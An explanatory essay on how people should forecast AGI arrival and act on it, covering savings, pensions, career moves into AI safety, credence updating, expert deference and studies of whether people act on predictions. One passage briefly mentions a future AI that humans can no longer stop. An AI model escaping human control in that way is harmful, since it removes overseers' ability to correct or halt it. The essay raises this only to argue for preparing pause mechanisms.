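*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that save because they expect richer households to gain more from AGI. In the model, AI replaces all human labour on an uncertain date, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on its wealth on that date. If a household has wealth *k* and the average is *K*, its share is proportional to (*k*/*K*)^λ. All households get equal shares if λ is 0, while a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more if λ is 1.

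With λ at 0, households expect to be much richer soon, so they have little reason to save. For the first 5 to 12 years, they consume more than the economy produces by running down its capital. With λ at 1, they start by saving around 80% of output, because a dollar of capital earns its usual return plus a slightly larger share of all future wages. Lenders therefore want far more interest. The one-year interest rate starts at 9.85% if households hold a timeline based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and at 16.34% if they hold one from the forecasting site Metaculus. With λ at 0, it is about 3% under either timeline.

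The households in the model are identical, so they all save the same amount and nobody's share grows. They give up consumption for nothing, and would all be better off if they could agree to save less. Maresca describes this as a form of prisoner's dilemma.

Real households are unlikely to save 80% of output, a figure Maresca calls extreme. The model leaves out extinction and gives everyone the same timeline. Its useful result is that people with the same timeline run down their savings if wealth will bring no advantage and save heavily if it will. That advantage depends on λ, which can't be inferred from a forecast of when AGI arrives.

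Buying shares in AI companies can partly insure a household against losing its wages, according to *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). In the paper's model, AI raises the economy's total consumption but lowers the share that ordinary households receive. If the total doubled while their share fell from 60% to 20%, those households would consume a third less than before. AI shares would pay off in that future and make up some of the loss. They could not make up all of it, because people cannot sell their future wages in advance or buy the private stakes in AI companies. Some people who fear AI also object to such investments on moral grounds. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI practical advice for the worried*, advises against investing in any AI company that might be short of funds, because the money would speed up AI development.

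### What the account allows

The rules of a pension can matter as much as the date of AGI. If the programmer's employer matches her contributions in full, each dollar she puts in becomes $8.64 by the time she is 65, and the threshold for *q* drops from 23% to under 12%. Even at a 50% risk per decade, a matched dollar is worth 1.08, so saving it narrowly beats spending it if she isn't impatient. Counting futures in which she has lost her wages would strengthen the case for saving.

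The calculations so far also assume that she can't touch the money for thirty years. In the United States she usually could. Mowshowitz puts the cost of emptying a retirement account early at 10% of the money, plus income tax and about a week's wait, and thinks the tax advantages outweigh the penalty after not very many years. He recommends saving to most of the normal extent, though he would rather call it building up assets than saving for retirement. (Apart from a mortgage, he advises against borrowing on the strength of an early date.)

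In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, the blogger jefftk (2024) makes a similar case for the Roth 401k, an American workplace retirement account funded from taxed income. Savers can move the money to a related account and withdraw their own contributions without tax or penalty, and after five years they have some ways to withdraw the investment gains too. The law also protects these accounts in bankruptcy better than ordinary savings. Some of the ways to withdraw money depend on the employer's permission, and none of them helps a saver who gets no warning. Still, an American who keeps paying in has given up much less than "money I can't have until 2056" suggests, so her contributions are weaker evidence of when she expects AGI.

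### Changing jobs

The programmer is also wondering whether to leave her job and work on AI safety. Let *p* be her credence that AGI is near, *d* the difference she would make if it is, and *c* what the move would cost her and the people who depend on her. As a first approximation, the value of switching is *p* × *d* − *c*. Say the cost is 10, in whatever unit she uses to compare such things:

| Difference she would make (*d*) | Value of switching at 20% | Value of switching at 80% | Best choice |
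|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −9 | −6 | Stay in both cases |
| 30 | −4 | +14 | Stay at 20%, switch at 80% |
| 100 | +10 | +70 | Switch in both cases |

Quadrupling her credence would change what she should do only if *d* lies between 12.5 and 50. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 and stays at an insurance company may think she would be of little use elsewhere, though she may not know *d* to within a factor of ten.

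Part of the difficulty is that *d* is what she adds by taking the job, which can differ from the value of the work she does. If she would achieve 100 and the next candidate would have achieved 90, she adds 10, plus whatever the other candidate goes on to do instead. If the post would have stayed empty, she adds the full 100. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave Qureshi (2026) reasons to think that many posts are hard to fill. He estimated that METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers effective, many said they were short of people for management, hiring, accounting and communications. Todd is not neutral, since he has spent 15 years encouraging such moves, but these shortages suggest that people without technical training should consider their comparative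 advantage before signing up for a machine learning course. An experienced office manager, for example, may add more as an office manager than by applying for a research job that has dozens of stronger applicants.

A nearer date can also lower the value of switching careers. If the programmer needs four years of retraining and AGI arrives in three, she will finish too late to make a difference. But Todd thinks people can move into many of these roles within months. Jurkovic doubts that most nontechnical plans will achieve anything in time.

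For other people the date hardly matters, because their work would also be useful if AGI came late. Suppose a move would make a difference of 40 if AGI is near and 30 if it isn't, again with a downside of 10. Its net value is 22 for someone with a credence of 20% and 28 for someone with a credence of 80%.

Much of the best-known career advice from people who worry about AI is about *d*. Raemon (2018) reported in *Taking AI Risk Seriously* what Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, would tell people who wanted to help. If they had saved enough to live on for three years, they should quit their jobs, study AI full-time, figure out what to do, and do it. Raemon found this a little extreme and added conditions. The savings should cover three years comfortably, so that people could spend six months to two years learning before they had to worry about money. The advice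 suited people who could already direct their own studies and weren't in the middle of something equally important.

Critch's reason was that very few people understood both the technical work and the politics between organisations, so those who did had nobody to delegate complicated tasks to. At the time, Raemon thought AGI was plausible within ten years and quite likely within thirty, which is a long timeline by the standards of 2026. Critch recommended a drastic step despite a modest *p* because he thought *d* was large.

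Someone who follows Critch's advice may save more than her colleagues while paying less into her pension, because living for three years without a salary requires large savings in an account she can reach. Critch also urged people to spend money to save time by taking taxis, ordering food and hiring assistants.

Family duties raise *c*, but treating them only as part of *c* can be misleading. A parent who has promised to look after a disabled child doesn't normally weigh that promise against a 60% chance of AGI. Many people treat such duties as limits on what they may choose, and pick the best option that remains. For people who can't change careers, Todd suggests donating, spreading accurate ideas about AI, and helping to build political support for a pause.

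### Earning a living until then

People also choose careers to support themselves, and expecting AGI soon doesn't clearly give them a financial reason to quit. Todd (2025) argues in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* that AI lowers the value of the skills it has and raises the value of the skills it lacks, so that average wages rise before they fall. Todd gave Qureshi the example of radiologists, who spend about a third of their time on the image analysis that AI does well. Faster analysis makes each of them perhaps 20 or 30% more productive, and American radiologists now earn around $500,000 a year. Todd recommends skills that are hard to automate fully and that make AI more useful, such as managing people or making judgement calls in messy situations.

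He also thinks a student who could become a consultant should not train as a plumber instead. Plumbers may well come to earn more than consultants, but the pay gap is so wide that this could take a long time. A young person with a short timeline has even less reason to give up the higher salary in the meantime.

If Todd is right, the years just before AGI could be the best-paid of the programmer's life, which is a reason to keep working and save. But his examples come from partly automated jobs, and they don't show how long the high pay would last. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) would prioritize goals with a deadline, such as getting a promotion or moving to a country likely to share in the wealth from AGI.

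### Planning for early and late dates

The programmer's forecast for AGI spreads over decades, though so far she has asked only whether it is near. Toby Ord argues that people should plan for the whole spread instead of picking a date and acting as if it were correct. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress.

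Ord once thought he had no time left to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, including the wait for the publisher. But he thinks there is only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He would be annoyed with himself if transformative AI did arrive that soon.

There are good reasons to give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each person's work will matter more. The world will look much as it does today, so it will be easier to tell which companies and officials to focus on. It will also be less prepared, so there will be more danger to avert. And work done for an early date often stays useful if AGI comes late, but a ten-year project won't help if AGI arrives in two years.

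Extra weight for early dates can change a plan, but only within limits. Compare a quick project worth 10 with a six-year project worth 30, and suppose that the quick one is worth twice as much if AGI arrives within the six years, while the slow one is then worth nothing:

| | Quick project | Six-year project |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within six years | 20 | 0 |
| AGI arrives later or never | 10 | 30 |
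| Expected value if the chance of early arrival is 60% | 16 | 12 |
| Expected value if the chance of early arrival is 20% | 12 | 24 |

The quick project is better if the chance of early arrival is above 50%, or above 67% without the doubling. The extra weight should apply to the value of the work, not to the forecast. A person who says "I plan as if it were 2028" may be choosing sensibly, but she has not predicted that AGI will arrive in 2028. If she also raised her probability, she would be counting the same consideration twice.

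Long projects can still be worth doing after a large discount for AI timelines, because the best ones are so valuable. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. His examples include founding organisations and research fields, writing books, finishing a PhD and rising through a government department. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But Ord chose this example with hindsight, and the many organisations that failed in their third year don't get written about, so the factor of three in the table may be generous for a typical long project.

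Late dates also call for different plans. By 2035 there will have been two more American presidential elections, and today's leading AI companies may no longer be ahead. Ord therefore suggests that people planning for later dates rely less on particular politicians and firms, keep an open mind about policies that would be impossible today, and spend less time on daily AI news. He also thinks they should avoid statements that would discredit them if AGI arrived late.

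Different people can plan for different AGI dates. Todd describes three timelines, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and says that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest. A senior official has influence now but might lose it at the next election, while a new graduate has almost none and may do more good by spending five years gaining some. Even if they had the same forecast, the official should put other work aside and act now, and the graduate should start a doctorate.

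It is less clear whether people who work on AI risk, as a group, plan too much around early dates. Ord suspects that they are betting on early arrival, not just hedging against it, though he admits that the full range of their work is hard to know. Others complain that much policy research assumes there will be decades to use it. Neither side can support its claim well without a count of who is working on what.

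### Health, children and exhaustion

Apart from the Italy trip, most of Levin's eleven recommendations have little to do with money. Several would be good advice in any decade: keep offline copies of irreplaceable files, see more of elderly relatives, make friends, cut down on social media, and grow in virtue. Levin adds that AI will be able to search photographs taken today for evidence of scandal, so people should assume that what they do in public will become known. Someone who rejected Levin's claims about AGI could follow these recommendations and lose very little.

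The rest of the list depends on AGI going well. Levin tells readers to give up motorcycles, because AI may extend healthy life and they could lose far more than the usual 45 years in a fatal crash. But if AGI kills everyone in ten years, they would lose only ten. If a good outcome means another 150 years of life, the expected loss exceeds 45 years only when the chance of a good outcome is above 25%. Most people who expect AGI soon put the chance higher than that, but anyone who puts it lower has less reason than usual to avoid the risk. Levin also expects most paralysed people who are middle-aged or younger to walk again, and advises patients to favour staying alive over risky treatments that might cure them today.

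Advice about having children conflicts. Levin says people shouldn't rush, because he expects fertility medicine in the 2030s to make having a baby in one's forties about as routine as it now is in one's thirties. Mowshowitz thinks people should have children even if the world may end, because a short life is better than none and because children give their parents something to protect. He would exempt only a handful of people with a unique position in AI safety. A commenter on his essay disagreed, fearing that a child might face suffering worse than death. Forecasting a date for AGI can't settle this disagreement. But following Levin's advice requires stronger evidence about timelines than taking the Italy trip does, because a couple who spend too much on holidays can save more later, while a couple who wait for a medical advance that comes ten years late may not be able to have children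 at all.

Mowshowitz also asked himself whether to stop planning and just have a good time. He thinks this would work for a few months, perhaps a year, and then feel hollow. He considers it worth bringing some pleasures forward, but says the benefit shrinks quickly as you do more of it. Even the shortest timelines he had seen in 2023 were long enough that he would have to live with the consequences.

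Overwork has the same problem. Raemon had been miserable for three years after deciding that the world was on fire, and had watched other people go the same way. He concluded that ten or twenty years is a marathon, but allowed that a time for sprinting might come. Paul Christiano now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, so some people may feel that the time has come. Suppose the programmer could do 30% more work for a year but would then be too exhausted to work for the next two. Sprinting would get her 1.3 years' worth of work. At a steady pace, she would do one year's worth if superintelligence arrived at the end of the first year and two if it arrived at the end of the second. Even if it were certain to arrive by the end of the second year, Christiano's odds would give her an average of about 1.7 years' worth.

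## How sure a forecaster should be, and how the number should move

The calculations about savings and careers took the programmer's credence as given. But forecasters keep revising their credences, and probability theory limits the revisions they can expect to make. A forecaster's credence today must equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

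Say a colleague of hers gives a 30% chance to AGI by 2030 and thinks there is an even chance that the next big model will move him to 45%. If the model disappoints him, he must drop to 15%, because half of 45 plus half of 15 is 30. If he would stay at 30% after a disappointment, his expected future credence is 37.5%, and he should hold that number already. In symbols, where *E* is the impressive model:

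P(AGI) = P(*E*) × P(AGI given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(AGI given not *E*)

The rule assumes that he expects to respond sensibly to what he learns. He can still predict which way his credence will move. The programmer gives a 20% chance to AGI in 2027 and a 50% chance to AGI by the end of 2029. If 2027 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her credence in AGI by the end of 2029 should fall to 37.5%, because the 30 percentage points she put on 2028 and 2029 are now 30 out of 80. She is 80% sure that her credence will fall, but she shouldn't lower it in advance, because it also has a 20% chance of rising to 100%.

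The rule also implies that forecasters should give at most a 1 in 10 chance that their credence will ever grow tenfold, and at most a 1 in 2 chance that it will ever double. A sceptic who is 1% sure that AGI is near should therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Likewise, someone who is 99% sure should be at least 90% sure of never falling to 90%, because that would mean their doubt had grown tenfold.

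### When the gut lags behind the head

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI in his 2023 essay "Predictable Updating about AI Risk". The same reasoning applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. He noticed that many people became much more worried each time a company released a better model. That makes sense for people the model surprised, but anyone who had expected it should already have been that worried.

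In his main example, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". If it is, he would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%, so his credence today should be 42%. But the model is still far off and doesn't feel real to him, so he imagines that seeing it would bring him to only 20%, which gives him a credence of 18% today. Someone could profit from this mistake by getting him to agree now that, if the model is scary smart, he will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. He would agree because he expects the ticket to be worth $20 to him by then, but it would actually be worth $50.

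Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. In a 2021 report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that, once such machines existed, he would be about 92% confident that everything would be fine. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

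Carlsmith thinks the arguments had convinced his head but not his gut. Early on, he remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was supposed to picture it covered in computers. In 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI agents in a simulated village and felt himself becoming more inclined to think that we live in a simulation, even though a friend had predicted such experiments months before and he had agreed. He felt less fear than his beliefs justified, unlike Gendler's visitors on the glass walkway, who feel more. He compares himself to a recruit who knows that the trenches will be unpleasant and is still shocked by them. He once took his lack of gut alarm as a reason for doubt, but he now gives it less weight.

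His main advice is to imagine the systems you already expect, ask what you would believe if you were looking at them, and move toward that belief now. It helps to consider each possibility separately. Someone might put the risk at under 1 in 1,000 until a leading journal publishes the case for it. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 1 in 1,000.

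The advice depends on trusting your future self, which Carlsmith usually does, because that person will have seen more. He makes an exception for known biases. For example, a man with a phobia of flying who knows he will think a crash likely once he is on board shouldn't raise his estimate today. Carlsmith also says you should trust your future self if a powerful AI turns out to feel less frightening than expected, not only if it feels more frightening.

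It can be reasonable to become steadily more worried. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and thinks one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign one mile down. She expects to pass that point without seeing one, which would raise her estimate to 10%. That rise is coherent, but a jump to 50% would not be, unless she had also learned something about the size of the waterfall.

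Carlsmith warns against applying any of this too strictly. Nobody has a full set of probabilities for their own future opinions, and a number that someone produces under pressure may mean very little. If an old estimate was wrong, he would rather say "oops" and correct it at once than change it gradually to look consistent.

The same test applies to people who shortened their timelines after this year's mathematical results. Patel's large revision is coherent if he had thought such results unlikely so soon, but someone who had confidently predicted them had little reason to change their estimate.

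One way to avoid the mistake is to write down in advance what would change your mind. A post on Wiblin's reading list does this in its title. Its author would move to much shorter timelines if Anthropic's model Mythos had really quadrupled the productivity of the company's staff. The rule then requires a move to longer timelines if the claim turns out to be false. Someone at 30% who would go to 60% if the claim were confirmed, and who gives it a 20% chance of being true, must drop to 22.5% on learning that it is false.

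### Doubt about the model

Many published timelines come from a model that turns estimates of AI progress into a probability of AGI for each year. If such a model gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2030, a forecaster who adopts that number unchanged is treating the model's assumptions as certain.

Suppose instead that she is 60% confident that the model is broadly right, and would give AGI by 2030 only a 20% chance if it is wrong. Her credence should then be

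0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

Her doubts have lowered the forecast by 28 points, but doubt can also raise a forecast. If the model's forecast had been 5%, the same mixture would give 11%. The result also depends on the probability she would give without the model. If that were 40%, the mixture with the model's original forecast would be 70%, so she should put as much thought into that number as into her trust in the model.

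If 2030 ends without AGI, she should also trust the model less, because that outcome had a 10% chance under the model and an 80% chance under the alternative. Her confidence in the model should fall from 60% to about 16%, so she should rely mostly on the alternative for later dates.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model shows why such doubt is reasonable. It extrapolates METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR (2026) cautions that the results are highly sensitive to how much the growth of the time horizon will speed up, and that there is little data on this. Forecasters must also judge how long a horizon AI needs before it can automate coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one after a single impressive AI model (Kokotajlo et al.). Running the forecasting model thousands of times with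 different settings accounts for some of this uncertainty, but not for the possibility that time horizon is the wrong thing to extrapolate. For example, METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most jobs that take people months involve working with others.

How confidently a forecaster can extend a trend also depends on whether its cause can continue. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a jump in performance in 2024 and 2025, when companies began letting models think before they answered. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to give models 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions, so the jump looked like a one-time gain. A forecaster who had seen only the rising scores would have been too confident that they would keep rising at that speed.

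### A dispute over short timelines

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue from July 2025, Tsvi asked the AI safety researcher Abram Demski how much evidence would justify a credence above 50%. Demski had given about a 60% chance of AGI within five years, while Tsvi put the chance by 2030 at around 1% or less. Tsvi said he would disagree with 15% too, but wouldn't find it as strange.

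Tsvi and Demski were talking about a very powerful kind of AI. Tsvi's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI as something that affects the world the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using the results to build powerful things. Demski preferred to call this superintelligence.

Demski argued that AI companies had repeatedly found a way past the limits of their methods. A model that only imitates human writing can't do much better than that writing. Training on people's ratings of its answers, which OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT in 2022, raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Training on problems with checkable answers, which produced the first "reasoning" models in 2024, raises it again. Such changes had come roughly every two years, so he expected one or two more before AI itself sped up the research.

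He didn't think AI had to be very creative to do that. AI research has always had more ideas than people to implement them, and a professor's vision might take several generations of students 30 years to build. Even an AI that could only find and combine existing ideas and write the code might reduce those decades to weeks. Humans could supply any creativity it lacked.

Tsvi replied that a mind able to do original science probably depends on several deep ideas that nobody has had yet. Such ideas come rarely, so giving researchers ten times as much free time would not produce them ten times as fast. He accepted that AI would speed up some of the work, but doubted it would more than double the speed of the research that mattered. He compared Demski's extrapolation to seeing carriages go from one horse to two, then four, then eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles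 did become that powerful, but only after people invented new kinds of engine.

He also thought people drew the wrong lesson from impressive AI. When a program holds a fluent conversation, we learn that it is more capable than we expected, but also that fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than we thought. He believed much of the recent progress came from absorbing the written record of human thought, which companies could do only once. He said you need to have seen the crucial parts of the first bridge work before you can predict that engineers will finish it within a few years.

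Tsvi was right that a high probability for the next five years requires knowing roughly what is missing. But he also argued that we know little about how far away AGI is, so we should spread our probability over a wide range of dates. Spreading it evenly over a century would still put 5% on the next five years. His 1% therefore depends on a belief that the missing ideas are many or hard, and he gave little direct evidence for that.

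Demski and Tsvi also disagreed about how the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, should change after 2030. Demski expected it to drop sharply around 2030, because companies could not keep multiplying their spending on computing power, and because failing to build AGI by then would count against their methods. Tsvi agreed that it could fall but not that it would fall so suddenly, since money and ideas often take longer than expected to have an effect.

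Demski wrote out what would have to happen for AI research to take off before 2030. Either one or two more changes in training would have to be enough, or bigger models would have to reach that point before funding ran out. Spelling out these steps led him to lower his credence from 50% to about 30%, though nothing else had changed.

### What has happened since

Tsvi named three things that language models would probably not do in the next few years:

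- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as those humans invent
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of 2025 after training on 300 times less data (he later thought that 1,000 or 3,000 times would capture his meaning better)

He said that new and interesting concepts from AI would shorten his timelines most.

Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, a column for Quanta Magazine, that 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, which is the Millennium Prize result Patel cited. Kakaes also reported that a language model had found a long-sought complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. These results count heavily against Tsvi's second prediction. Someone could still defend it by arguing that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents and that a long human research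 programme made the Navier–Stokes proof possible.

These results don't settle his prediction about concepts, because humans had posed both problems and defined singularities and complex structures. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, reports that mathematicians were saying that summer that AI could carry out work but not decide its direction. This fits Ord's observation that such systems ask few deep new questions. The results also have no bearing on how much training data a model needs.

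Tsvi's doubt about research speed is harder to check. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a clear speed-up in mathematics and in the discovery of security vulnerabilities, but none in records for seven optimisation problems, including training a small language model quickly and multiplying matrices with fewer steps. METR's later investigation at Anthropic did find the doubling in speed that helped persuade Patel. Tsvi could accept all of this and reply that the companies are still not looking for the ideas that matter. Unless he then said what research does count, no finding about speed could change his mind.

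Demski said he would move toward longer timelines if models still played unfamiliar games worse than a child at the end of 2025. He excluded Pokémon because companies could train for it specifically. Software has since become a more closely watched test than games.

Cole Wyeth, who commented on the dialogue, thought the strongest argument against short timelines was that AI was bad at acting on its own. For example, Anthropic's Claude could not run a vending machine business sensibly. He said time horizons above 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind, and competent independent behaviour would make him at least 75% confident in short timelines. He has since conceded that Kokotajlo "easily won our bet on task lengths". According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, although the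 estimate is rough because METR has few very long tasks.

If those tasks are realistic enough, the result of Wyeth's test favours short timelines. But success depends heavily on the kind of task. Early in the year, Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would do half of all software tasks that take people years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. It expected 90% reliability only on tasks that take people hours or days. The results of running a business are rarely so easy to check. The evidence since July 2025 supports Demski more than Tsvi, and a forecaster who held Tsvi's 1% should have raised it by a large factor. That evidence doesn't show whether Demski's original 60% was right.

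### Other people's forecasts

Demski said at the start of the dialogue that his timelines depended on whom he had talked to last. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Tsvi and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. If he can predict how a conversation will move him, he should take both sets of arguments into account before either conversation. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. The average of estimates written down over several weeks is probably a better guide than the latest estimate.

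Forecasters can't avoid relying on other people's judgment. A forecaster's independent impression is what she would believe from her own reasoning alone, while her all-things-considered view also gives weight to what other informed people think. She should use the all-things-considered view to make decisions about her pension, but publishing only that view can mislead others.

Imagine four forecasters who publish in turn. The first has an independent impression of 60%, and the other three have 30%. Each later forecaster publishes a number halfway between their own impression and the average of what is already public:

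| Forecaster | Independent impression | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 45% |
| Third | 30% | 41% |
| Fourth | 30% | 39% |
| Average | 37.5% | 46% |

A reader sees four people who roughly agree, and can't tell that three of them would have said 30% on their own. In this information cascade, the first forecaster's opinion has entered the average four times. *Tools for deferring gracefully* lists cascades among the dangers of deference, along with failures that many people share and the false impression that a question is settled. Publishing both numbers would let readers count each person's reasoning once.

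Even forecasters who don't copy one another can be reacting to the same news. *AI in mathematics 2026* mentions a mathematician who left academia for OpenAI on the day he received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. If ten people shorten their timelines on hearing this, a reader who then defers to all ten is counting one mathematician's career move ten times.

Social pressure makes agreement even less informative. Suppose that in an open-minded group, a colleague would say "AGI is near" 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it weren't. Hearing him say it should move a listener who starts at 30% to about 56%. If doubters in the group seemed unserious and mostly went along with the others, he might say it 80% of the time even if it were false, and hearing it should move the listener only to about 33%. The pressure can also favour long timelines, as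 in a university department or a ministry where talk of AGI sounds foolish. Carlsmith thinks that when people fail to change their minds, the reason is more often embarrassment, status or loyalty to a group than respect for their old estimates.

Wide surveys offer some protection because they include people outside any one circle. They also reduce selection bias. People who already think AGI is near are more likely to spend years studying when it will arrive, so agreement among specialists partly reflects who chose the subject. Both are good reasons to take the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seriously.

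But people can know a lot about AI without having studied when AGI will arrive, and a large panel of them can share the same outdated view. People who study the question full-time notice changes sooner and can usually say which assumption they would revise. Past forecasting scores can help in choosing between the two groups, though they mostly cover questions about the next year or two.

The panel's median expert views imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Even Erdil, who argues against short timelines, has a median of 2040 for full automation, so the gap between the panel and the specialists isn't only due to enthusiasts. Someone who trusted both forecasts equally would put the chance at about 35% by the end of the 2030s. The specialists deserve somewhat more weight than that because the panel answered before the summer's mathematical results, but the panel's forecast should still count.

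### The same number, held more or less firmly

A credence is resilient to the extent that new evidence would not move it. An atom with a half-life of ten years has a 50% chance of decaying within ten years, and studying the atom won't change that number. But a 50% credence in AGI within ten years could be 30% or 70% a year from now. Greenblatt was reporting low resilience when he called his guesses unstable, and Demski's 20-point drop during one conversation is another sign of it.

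For a bet that someone must accept or refuse today, resilience makes no difference. It matters when she can wait and learn more, especially if she can't undo the choice. Suppose the programmer is thinking of resigning from a job she could never get back. Resigning is worth 10 to her if AGI is near and costs her 5 if it isn't. If she waits a year, the benefit falls to 8. Her credence that AGI is near is 40%, and it is either firm or equally likely to become 70% or 10% within the year:

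| | Resign now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 40% | +1 | +0.2 |
| 40% that will become 70% or 10% | +1 | +2.05 |

If her credence is firm, she should resign now, because she would learn nothing by waiting. If it is shaky, she should wait, then resign if it rises to 70% and stay if it falls to 10%. She would have much less reason to wait if her employer would take her back, because she could resign now and return if her credence fell.

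Waiting sometimes can't be undone, as may be the case for a couple who put off having children until fertility medicine improves. An uncertain forecast is a reason for them not to wait. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, because they can lift a pause on AI development if it proves unnecessary, but they can't recall an AI that humans can no longer stop. If their estimate of when such an AI might arrive could change by years within a few months, they have good reason to prepare ways to halt development before they are sure they will need them.

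## Experiments and surveys on whether people act on what they predict

Researchers have tested the programmer's friend's assumption that people act on predictions they believe, using a doomsday congregation and wealthy investors. Most of the congregation turned down easy money that would have arrived after the date they expected the world to end. The investors' holdings also followed their forecasts, but only about a tenth as strongly as a standard theory implies.

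### Five dollars now, or $500 after the end of the world

The radio preacher Harold Camping taught that the world would end on May 21, 2011. In the weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, after the predicted end (*The economics of faith*, 2016). They made the same offer to a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but had set no date.

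Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when they could have had $500 by waiting. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for far smaller sums.

The choice measures belief. If someone thinks there is a chance *q* that money will still be useful to her in four weeks, the later payment is worth *q* × $500 to her, so if she prefers $5 now, her *q* is below 1%. A follower who gave Camping's date a 90% chance would have waited for any payment over $50, and one who gave it a 50% chance for any payment over $10. Impatience, or doubt that a stranger would return with the money, could also lead people to take the $5, but the Adventists had the same reasons to be impatient or suspicious.

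Loyalty is harder to rule out. A follower with private doubts might still have felt that taking the later money would betray God. Augenblick and colleagues allow for something like this by modelling faith as a "demand for beliefs", following Pascal's wager, in which believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is so large. People who hold a belief for its rewards should give it up once it costs them enough money. An offer of $500 changed almost nobody's choice, but that is a small inducement for someone who thinks her salvation is at stake.

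Only a few dozen people took part, but the result is so lopsided that the small sample matters less than usual. It is good evidence that Camping's followers believed what they said. Someone who professed the belief without expecting it to come true, like Yudkowsky's man who claims to have a dragon in his garage, would have found a reason to take the $500. The result also shows that religious conviction can determine a decision about money, at least in a group as committed as this one.

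The same offer would reveal much less about the programmer, who gives a 20% chance to AGI in 2027. Suppose she thinks money will become worthless when AGI arrives, and she can have $100 now or a larger sum at the start of 2028. She should wait if the later sum is above $125. With Christiano's one-in-three chance, the threshold would be $150, while someone as certain as Camping's followers would take the $100 over $10,000 later. Plenty of people who have never thought about AGI would want an extra $25 or $50 for waiting a year, so her answer would look much like theirs. The difference would be even smaller if she expects money to stay useful for a while after AGI.

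### What investors do with their forecasts

Investors are a better comparison for her because they hold moderate opinions about an uncertain future and have a lot of money at stake. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) surveyed American customers of the investment company Vanguard every two months from February 2017 to June 2020. It asked what return they expected from the US stock market over the next year, and matched their answers with anonymised records of what each person owned and traded.

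The survey received 46,419 responses from Vanguard customers. The average respondent was about 60 and held $520,000 at Vanguard, two thirds of it in stocks. Fewer than one in twenty customers contacted for the first time replied, and those who did were richer and traded more often than those who didn't. If anything, such people probably act on their forecasts more than most.

Optimists did hold more stocks. For each extra percentage point of return that people expected, they had 0.69 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. To judge whether that is a lot, Giglio and colleagues compared it with a textbook model by the economist Robert Merton, in which an investor should choose

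share in stocks = (expected return − safe interest rate) / (γ × variance of returns)

where γ measures how much she dislikes risk. Stock returns have historically had a standard deviation of about 20% a year, which makes the variance 0.04. With a γ of 4, a fairly typical value, each extra point of expected return should add 1/(4 × 0.04) = 6.25 points to the share in stocks. That is about nine times what the investors did.

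This is a problem for anyone who relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people want or believe from what they choose. If two investors' forecasts differ by five points, the shares of their portfolios held in stocks should differ by 31 points according to the model, but the typical difference is about 3.5. An observer who saw only the portfolios and trusted the model would conclude that the forecasts differed by about half a point.

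Extreme caution can't explain the gap. A risk aversion coefficient (γ) of 36 would produce the observed 0.69, but investors that cautious would keep less than 5% of their money in stocks, and these investors kept 67.5%.

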